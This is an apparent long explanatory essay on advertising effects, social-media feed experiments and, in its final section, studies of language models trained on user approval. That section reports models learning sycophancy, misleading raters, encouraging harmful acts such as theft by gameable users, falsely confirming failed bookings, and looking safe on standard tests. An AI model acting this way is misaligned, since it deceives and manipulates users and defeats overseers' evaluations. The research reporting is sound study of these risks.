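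Shapiro and colleagues also suggest that managers have reasons not to find out whether their advertising is profitable. A marketing manager whose campaigns turn out to be unprofitable may lose her job. A manager who believes that advertising works may dismiss a low estimate as noise, which is reasonable if the estimates are noisy and the belief is right. The researchers talked to managers and found support for both explanations, but could not prove either. Overspending therefore shows that these firms are poor optimisers, not that persuasion is secretly profitable. A firm that can't measure the effect of its advertising can't reliably tell whether improving the product would be cheaper.

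### Targeted and AI-written advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned 0.5 per cent of its users to a group that sees no advertisements in the main feed. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025) offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be real. From 53,083 answers, they estimated that the median user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook if they saw no advertisements and $31.04 if they did, a difference well within the margin of error.

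By Becker and Murphy's test, these advertisements seem to be neither much of a good nor much of a bad. But the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of more than $3.18 a month, so it could have missed a cost of a dollar or two. That threshold equalled Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide at the time. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook. The offers measured only how much people valued Facebook. If years of advertisements had given someone a taste for expensive trainers, the cost would appear in her spending on shoes, and she might not consider it a cost.

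Users with advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than those without. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, found a similarly modest effect. American users given a browser extension that hid 82 per cent of the advertisements spent 6 per cent more time on the site. For other users, the extension replaced their advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Their clicks fell sharply, and in the long run they spent 13 per cent less time on Facebook. Neither change affected how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook. Targeting finds people who are more likely to click, but they could be those with the most use for the product or those who are easiest to persuade.

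AI models can now write advertisements too. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. It was trained by a method similar to RLHF, but with clicks in place of raters' choices. Where advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture and audience, the researchers treated the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. In a ten-week test in 2024 with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those with AdLlama got a 6.7 per cent higher click rate than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements.

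Jiang and colleagues would rather have trained on purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, which is Lewis and Rao's problem again. The model therefore learned what makes people click, whether or not they go on to buy. Even if sales rose by the same 6.7 per cent as clicks, the extra advertising in the worked example would sell 149 more units instead of 140. The median brand with a positive elasticity would need advertisements more than five times as effective for a typical week of television advertising to pay for itself. Online advertising may start from a higher elasticity, and AdLlama was a small model by current standards, but a 6.7 per cent improvement is far too small to change the comparison with a better product.

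Other comparisons between AI-made and human-made advertisements give mixed results:

- **Display advertisements.** *AI in Disguise*, a study that the advertising company Taboola commissioned, compared hundreds of thousands of live advertisements. According to AdNews, in *Study: AI ads match human creative*, the AI-made ones had a click rate of 0.76 per cent and the human-made ones 0.65 per cent, but the two did about equally well under the strictest statistical controls. They worked best when they didn't look AI-made, as the Technical University of Munich notes in its summary.
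- **Instagram pictures.** INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes a test for an outdoor-activities company, in which AI-made pictures got a click rate of 0.98 per cent and a professional designer's got 0.65 per cent. The system had used field tests to find pictures that worked, so some of the advantage may come from the testing.
- **Human and AI teams.** In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), advertisements made by people working with an AI did no better on the social network X than those made by people working together, over 4.9 million views. An AI rater had expected the first group to get more clicks.
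- **Stated preferences.** Participants in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) liked AI-written advertisements about as much as human ones when both matched the reader's personality, and more when both used general principles of persuasion.

Nearly all of these results measure clicks or opinions, and none measures a lasting change in what people want. They also come from showing people a line of text or a picture for a few seconds, which is a much weaker way to influence someone than a conversation.

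### Preferences that last for decades

Advertising could still be worth more than the sales data suggest if it slowly builds a lasting preference. People who move house provide some evidence of how long preferences last. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) combined data on American households' purchases of packaged goods with data on where they had lived before. Movers see the same shelves, prices and advertisements as their new neighbours, so if they still buy differently, their past is a likely reason. The researchers found that brand preferences last a very long time and explain 40 per cent of the differences in brands' market shares between regions.

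For example, suppose a coffee brand has 60 per cent of the market in one region and 40 per cent in another. If preferences account for 40 per cent of the gap, people who move from the first region to the second would at first buy the brand about 48 per cent of the time. Such loyalty is very valuable to the first brand in a market and makes it hard for a new one to enter.

The television study would miss most of an effect like this because it compares each store only with itself. That removes any permanent difference between regions, even one that decades of advertising created. The two findings can therefore both be right. Another month of advertising for a brand that everyone knows may do almost nothing, even if the brand's early advertising was well worth its cost.

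Under the formula for customers who stay, a brand with the median budget and elasticity and a 30 per cent margin would break even if about 94 per cent of the business won by advertising remained each year, which is a demanding condition. When Shapiro and colleagues assumed that advertising doesn't fade at all within a year, the median elasticity was lower, at 0.007. The movers' loyalty need not come from advertising, because they also grew up with what their parents bought and what the local shops stocked, and using a product can itself create a habit.

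### Tastes, beliefs and awareness

Researchers need to know more than what people bought to tell whether an advertisement changed their tastes, misled them or simply made them aware of the product. At eBay, it helped to know which customers were new, because advertisements that win new customers but make no difference to regular ones probably work by making people aware of the site.

To separate beliefs from tastes, *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) compared the choices of shoppers with different knowledge of medicines. At the time, a hundred Bayer aspirins cost $6.29 at the pharmacy chain CVS, while a hundred of its own-brand aspirins, with the same dose of the same ingredient, cost $1.99. Across headache pills, the average shopper chose the national brand 26 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for pharmacists.

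Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so the researchers compared people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter. They also asked shoppers to name the active ingredients in well-known headache pills. Shoppers who named them all correctly were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand than those who named none correctly. Health workers who no longer worked also bought more own-brand pills, so free samples at work can't fully explain the difference.

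People therefore seem to pay most of the extra for branded headache pills because they don't know that the cheaper ones are equivalent. In the researchers' model, if everyone knew as much as a pharmacist or doctor and prices stayed the same, the national brands would lose half of their profits on these pills before fixed costs. The brands' makers have a strong reason not to correct the mistake, but the data don't show that their advertising caused it. The effect of knowledge seemed larger for more heavily advertised products, which could mean that advertising misleads people or that firms advertise most where buyers know least. Some buyers may also get real relief from believing in the brand, so learning the truth could make them worse off.

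The results for food were different. Chefs bought more own-brand salt, sugar and baking soda than other people, but across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2 per cent on average. Ignorance therefore explains little of what people pay for branded food. Chefs may buy branded food because the recipe is better, because advertising or childhood habit gave them a taste for it, or because they enjoy the brand itself. Their purchases can't show which of these reasons applies.

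## Field experiments: what apps and feeds do to their users

Purchases rarely show how much of a product's appeal is habit, but an experiment can. If an app is habit-forming, people who are paid to use it less will keep using it less after the payments end. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with social media in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

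### Paying people to cut down

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That is about $2.50 for each hour off the apps. The group heard about the offer three weeks before it began. The table compares this group with people who got no offer.

| Period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | 5 minutes less |
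| Three weeks of payments | 56 minutes less |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19 minutes less |
| Next three weeks | 12 minutes less |

Use fell by 39 per cent during the paid weeks, so people must have valued much of their time on these apps at less than $2.50 an hour. The last two rows show the effect of habit. Cutting back for three weeks still reduced use by 12 minutes a day in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended.

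The experiment only reduced use, and the habit effect may be weaker when use is increased. If it is equally strong, a platform that got people to spend an extra hour a day for three weeks would get about 20 extra minutes a day for the next three weeks, and 13 for the three after that. Together, those later minutes are more than half the original extra time, and the platform would get them without further effort. But by the last three weeks about four fifths of the effect would have faded, so a platform that gave something up to build the habit would have to recover it fairly quickly.

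Participants foresaw the habit but hardly acted on it. They predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. Someone who expects to earn money for low use in three weeks has a reason to start breaking the habit now, much as Gruber and Köszegi's smokers cut down before a tax rise. Yet participants' early reduction was only about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take the habit fully into account, as Becker and Murphy's far-sighted consumer does.

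### Limits people set for themselves

Separately, Allcott and colleagues let a random group set daily time limits for each app. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most people then had to wait for more time or could not get any that day. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78 per cent set limits tight enough to matter and kept them until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they gave up $4.20 to keep the function for another three weeks. People who already use Instagram only as much as they planned have no reason to pay for a limit, so this is good evidence of a self-control problem.

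The 22 minutes understate the long-run effect, because each unplanned minute also strengthens the habit. Using a model that includes both self-control problems and habit, the researchers estimated that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent. Roughly speaking, 22 of those minutes come from a weakness that people already have, and the other 26 from the way past use has changed what they want today. The estimate relies on some simplifying assumptions, such as that the habit fades by the same fraction in each period, but most of the alternatives the researchers tried made the effect larger.

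The average hides large differences. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They also give several reasons for caution:

- The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people spent more time on their phones. Short videos have since become much more popular.
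- Participants had volunteered and did not represent American adults in general. Adjusting for their age, sex, income and similar characteristics raised the estimate.
- The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use. Simply offering the function would probably have had less effect.
- Nobody under 18 took part, although much of the public debate is about children.

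The experiment also varied only how much people used the apps, so it can't separate the appeal of the content from the effect of design features such as endless scrolling. App design was the issue when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026.

### What overuse costs

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks. That is about $80 a year per user, or $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. By comparison, they cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. So someone can use a product much more than they planned to and still be better off with it than without it.

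Unplanned use makes up almost a third of the total, at 48 minutes a day, or about 17 hours over three weeks. Each unplanned hour therefore costs the user only about 27 cents. On this estimate, people mostly enjoy the extra time but would have enjoyed something else slightly more.

Experiments that paid people to leave a platform also found small gains. In one, four weeks without Facebook raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from being happier than 50 per cent of people to being happier than about 54 per cent. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a larger experiment by academics and Meta researchers with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen part of each group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Allcott and colleagues report that an additional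 five weeks off either platform improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

People feel slightly better without Facebook, but in the experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user wanted more than $30 to give it up for a month. Habit and weak self-control could explain this. Another possible explanation is that leaving alone is worse than leaving with friends, because a person who leaves alone misses the conversations their friends still have there.

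Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors (2025) tested this second explanation with college students who used TikTok or Instagram. On average, the students wanted to be paid to quit while others stayed, but would themselves pay to have everyone quit, including them. Suppose each of 1,000 students wants $50 to quit alone and would pay $20 for all of them to quit. A researcher who asks only about quitting alone will conclude that the app is worth $50,000 to the students, although together they would pay $20,000 to be rid of it.

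Some estimates of consumer surplus come from offering people money to leave a platform one at a time. These estimates count the fear of missing out as a benefit, so they may greatly overstate what the platforms are worth. An app can also keep its users without serving them better or changing their tastes, because its popularity makes life without it worse.

### What people click on and what they say they want

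Payments and limits change how long people spend on an app, while platforms mostly change what people see, by ranking posts by expected engagement. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply or stay on it for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

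| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger of the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

Overall, the algorithm served people slightly better than the plain list, but by their own account it did worse with political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so engagement and satisfaction moved in opposite directions for part of the feed, much as in Kleinberg and colleagues' chip bowl example. Readers felt worse about their opponents right after reading a tweet, but Milli and colleagues did not test whether this lasted.

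The researchers also built an alternative feed from the tweets people said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Following people's stated wishes can therefore make a feed more one-sided. However, the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform with millions might find civil tweets from opponents that readers would welcome.

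X's feed algorithm may promote unwanted posts because it treats arguing as a sign of interest. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and looked for these values in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts that the algorithm favoured, the correlation was −0.15. When the study was repeated, the correlation for favoured posts was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

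People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts at odds with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of users' actions, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a reply counted 27 times as much as any other action, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. Someone who argues with a post could therefore be shown more posts they disagree with.

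Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether this loop really occurs, and their data on individual actions came from only 149 people. If it does occur, the algorithm can increase engagement without changing the user's values. It shows her more of something that annoys her, and its model of her becomes less accurate as it collects more replies.

### Switching the algorithm off

To test whether feeds also change attitudes, researchers have to alter a feed and survey the same people later. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. For three months, they gave a random group of users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one.

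People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. There was no significant change in their political knowledge or attitudes, including *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The fall in time shows that the algorithm keeps people on the platforms longer, but not whether they were happier with it.

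*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports another experiment from the same months, with 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers showed a random group about a third less content from people and pages that shared their politics. According to Iyer, this had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent. So although the results seem to show that feeds affect how people spend their time but not what they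 believe, replacing the ordinary version of the algorithm might have had a different effect, on attitudes as well as on what people saw.

Three months may also be too short, especially for people who have used the algorithm for years. If it has already changed them, switching it off won't necessarily undo the change.

### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, the researchers paid people to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24 per cent of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so some people switched in each direction and the rest kept the feed they had. In all, 4,965 participants completed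 the final survey.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

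A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to being more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. Among people who had used the chronological feed, for example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm on also made people's views of the Ukrainian president less favourable. It did not make people more Republican or more hostile to the other party.

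The effect probably lasts because people keep following the accounts they chose while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, conservative accounts would have supplied about 60 per cent more of its posts than they did for people who never switched the algorithm on. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already had.

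This also fits the experiments in which people left Facebook and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it in 2020 lowered support for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond to the algorithm differently from people who hadn't. They were older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for everything. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, all on one platform in one summer. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a real feed can change its users' opinions, and it explains why experiments that switch an algorithm off can miss the effect.

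### YouTube's recommendations

The role of YouTube's algorithm in leading viewers step by step to extreme videos is contested, according to *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), a review of research on AI and radicalisation. The review describes an early audit in which YouTube often directed viewers of milder far-right channels to more extreme ones. One reason for the dispute is some evidence that YouTube began steering people away from extreme content in some contexts around 2019. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them.

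Audits record what YouTube recommends but don't measure how the recommendations affect viewers. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested those effects in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using real videos on a site that looked like YouTube. They made the recommendations either politically balanced or slanted. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. But the experiments were short, so they can't rule out slower changes from following new channels for months.

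### A feed with a different aim

If hostile content greatly increases engagement, reducing it should greatly reduce the time users spend on a platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, over six months around the 2024 American election. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third added news from a range of reliable sources.

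Across the five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would undo about two and a half years of the gap's long-run rise in the United States, although the researchers' full index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. An earlier experiment that reordered posts on X found a similar fall of 2.1 points after ten days.

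Active use fell by only 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X, so platforms may be able to make users a little less hostile with almost no loss of engagement. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its own ranking, because people who write posts would adapt to it too.

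This result suggests that a company's choice of ranking can slightly change people's attitudes, even when those attitudes have little effect on how much they use the platform. It doesn't show that the usual algorithms had made people more hostile, because adding friendlier posts can reduce hostility whatever caused it.

### Do feeds make people easier to predict?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm which maximises clicks learns what people like and also learns to change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. In his view, it tends to make users more extreme because people with extreme political views are more predictable.

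For this to be true, feeds have to change people in ways that make them more predictable. The experiment on X, which shifted users' views on the war in Ukraine, shows that feeds can change people. But such a shift needn't make someone's next click easier to predict, and none of the feed experiments measured predictability. Greater extremity would be indirect evidence of it, yet neither switching X's algorithm on nor switching Facebook's off affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

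Making users more predictable is also only one way to get more clicks. A user who comes to enjoy every topic will click more often, and the algorithm will no longer have to predict which topic she prefers. An algorithm that could change people as Russell describes might therefore broaden some users' interests instead of making them more extreme.

Finally, training has to favour the changes because they raise the reward. Twitter's algorithm scored each tweet by the engagement it was likely to get, which gives no direct credit for changing what the user will click on next month. A/B tests could still reward such changes indirectly, but nobody has shown that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because they turned users into better customers. Such posts may have been more engaging at the time, or the company may have preferred them. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already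 favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform.

Russell's claim is therefore plausible but untested on real users. The clearest demonstrations of it are still simulations, by Krueger and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues.

A direct test would need at least three groups of similar people with access to the same posts. One group would get an algorithm trained only on the next click, another an algorithm trained on use over many months, and the third a random selection. Afterward, everyone would use the same random feed for a while. The researchers could then train a new model for each group, using equal amounts of data from that feed, and compare how well each model predicted its group's choices.

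If Russell is right, the second group should be the most predictable, and showing things to its members should have become more profitable. Everyone would need to see the same feed at the end. Otherwise, a group might look predictable only because its algorithm had stopped offering it much choice. The researchers should also ask people whether they are glad of any change in their tastes, since a welcome change, such as learning to love chess videos, may also make someone more predictable.

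None of the experiments described here does all of this. Gauthier and colleagues come closest to showing that an algorithm's influence can outlast its use, but they did not compare algorithms with different horizons or give everyone the same feed afterwards. Researchers would also need about 17,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a shift as small as 0.03 standard deviations, or somewhat fewer if they also surveyed them beforehand. A large platform could run such a test on a small fraction of its users.

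Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that their participants saw, and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. These records may give outside researchers some of the data they need to check whether people who kept the ordinary feeds became easier to predict over the six months than people whose feeds had changed.

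## Training experiments: what language models learn from approval

Anyone can download a small language model, train it on approval and compare its answers before and after. This lets outside researchers find out what the model learns from approval, which they can't do with Facebook's or X's algorithm because they can't retrain it. They can also study what people approve of.

### What raters prefer

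In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from training data collected by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In each pair, someone had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled the pairs by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model using only these labels predicted 71 per cent of people's choices.

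Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user would win at most about 56 of 100 comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward difference of at most about a quarter of a point. But a model can earn this small reward whenever the user has a view to agree with.

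Claude 2's reward model and human raters both chose true answers less reliably when the truth was harder to establish. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and had the reward model choose between an answer that agreed with the user's mistake and one that corrected it. It chose the agreeing answer over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, though the comparison was lopsided because the agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but they still lost 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The human raters were judging someone else's mistake and had nothing to gain from flattery, but they couldn't look anything up.

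Using this reward model had mixed effects. The last stage of Claude 2's training made it more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's errors. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy became rarer. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before that stage, so approval can't have been the only cause.

Later studies disagreed about which stage of training sycophancy starts in. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, to finished chatbots.

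If a prompt includes someone's claim that the answer is B, even a base model moves towards B, and it moves further when the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user objects to a model's answer, base models largely keep it, while every version with further training backs down more often. If the user also names another answer, most of the trained models abandon answers they held firmly about as often as ones they held loosely, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

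Some of the further training doesn't use approval, so approval is again only part of the explanation. All 13 versions were also small by current standards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes correcting the part that approval causes by training the model as usual but preventing it from agreeing with users more than it did before.

### Wrong answers that look right

A model can also get a better rating by making its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about a long text and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Raters then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

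| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at either task. The chance that a rater catches an error, a term in the approval formula, fell from 0.53 to 0.30 in the second row. After training, the model that answered questions argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The model that wrote programs made them harder to read, so raters relied on running a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

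These results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen still considers the set-up realistic, but the commenter is not convinced.

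The raters may well have accepted more wrong answers, as the table shows. But that would show only that a model can learn to fool people when its reward is badly flawed, not that ordinary RLHF teaches it to. In the full critique, Chandna and his co-authors don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Thumbs up from simulated users

Carroll had earlier helped lead an experiment on that incentive, with users in place of paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10.

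The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made the model more likely to give answers like those in the first group and less likely to give answers like those in the second. The new version then talked to more users, and the process repeated. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the researchers generated about 128,000 conversation openings in four settings.

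In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The model often agreed with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with extreme views. In the therapy-talk setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal, and gave high ratings to answers that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. When one user, a pharmacist, considered selling the pharmacy's medicines to pay for her gambling, the trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

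In both cases, the model earned a high rating by appealing to an opinion or desire the user already had. Users rated the answer before it had any consequences. Encouragement could change what a real person does, but this training didn't reward the model for that.

In the booking setting, users wanted a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or a ticket. The chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave lower ratings if the chatbot told them. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, which gave users a false belief, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book yet. Sometimes it cast doubt on the plan instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. If the user gives up the trip, they no longer mind that there is no booking, so the chatbot has changed what they want, at least until the end of the conversation.

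The advice setting is the clearest case of a model changing what people do. Users were wondering whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. Those who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. The extra reward came only after the user had acted, so this is an influence incentive with a horizon of two exchanges.

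None of the settings tests for a lasting change in taste. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback *gaming* rather than *tampering* because the model mostly exploited the way users already gave feedback, without changing their values. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, where slower kinds of influence might be rewarded, but training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two exchanges.

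### Singling out two users in a hundred

Many people who tell a chatbot therapist about their drinking presumably don't want encouragement to drink. So the researchers divided the therapy users into a *gameable* group, who rewarded such encouragement, and the rest, who rewarded good advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot's memory function might keep. These profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them the encouragement they rewarded while giving everyone else suitable advice.

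Suppose 2 per cent of users are gameable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. Encouraging everyone would lower the model's average rating by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it slightly, by 0.06 points, without lowering anyone else's rating.

The model has to recognise these users, though. With the same numbers, encouragement increases expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue must therefore be at least 49 times as common among them as among other users. A profile that calls someone gullible can be that good a clue, and so can an irrelevant detail. In a further test, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster.

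In another test, neither the profile nor the opening message showed which users were gameable, so the model had to infer it from their later messages. It gave harmful answers to 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of the others. Half of the users in that test were gameable. If only 2 per cent had been, then at the same rates only 7 per cent of the users who received harmful answers would have been gameable. The rest would have rated those answers poorly, so training would probably have made the model much more cautious.

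Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. They mainly reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough, because a model can learn during training to identify them. The 2 per cent result supports this well if a chatbot keeps notes on its users, but much less well if it has no information about them when they start talking.

They also repeated the basic experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of Llama, and again found much more harmful behaviour after training. These are all small models from 2024. A stronger model might be better at spotting gameable users, but also at giving them help they would rate highly. The paper relies on Wen and colleagues' experiment for evidence from real people, so the bugs in that experiment weaken this paper's case too.

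The model also had little chance to earn a high rating honestly, which is a more important limitation when comparing the difficulty of serving users with that of misleading them. The booking tool consistently failed, and gameable therapy users disliked good advice. If the tool had worked on a second attempt, training might have taught the model to try again. The experiment shows that, even after safety training, a model can quickly learn harmful behaviour when nothing else earns ratings as high. The researchers say it wasn't designed to measure how often that happens in real use.

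### Safety training and filters

A developer who trained on user feedback would normally add safety training as well. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, but it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The safety data did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence that the models were safe.

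They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Another version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In conversations about therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful answers, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

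In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of them instead. This is arguably worse, because users will discover a false booking by the time they reach the airport but may never suspect that the chatbot had an ulterior reason for questioning the trip.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2 per cent of therapy users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training. A model that behaves badly with one user in fifty looks normal on average, and a general test may not include any such users.

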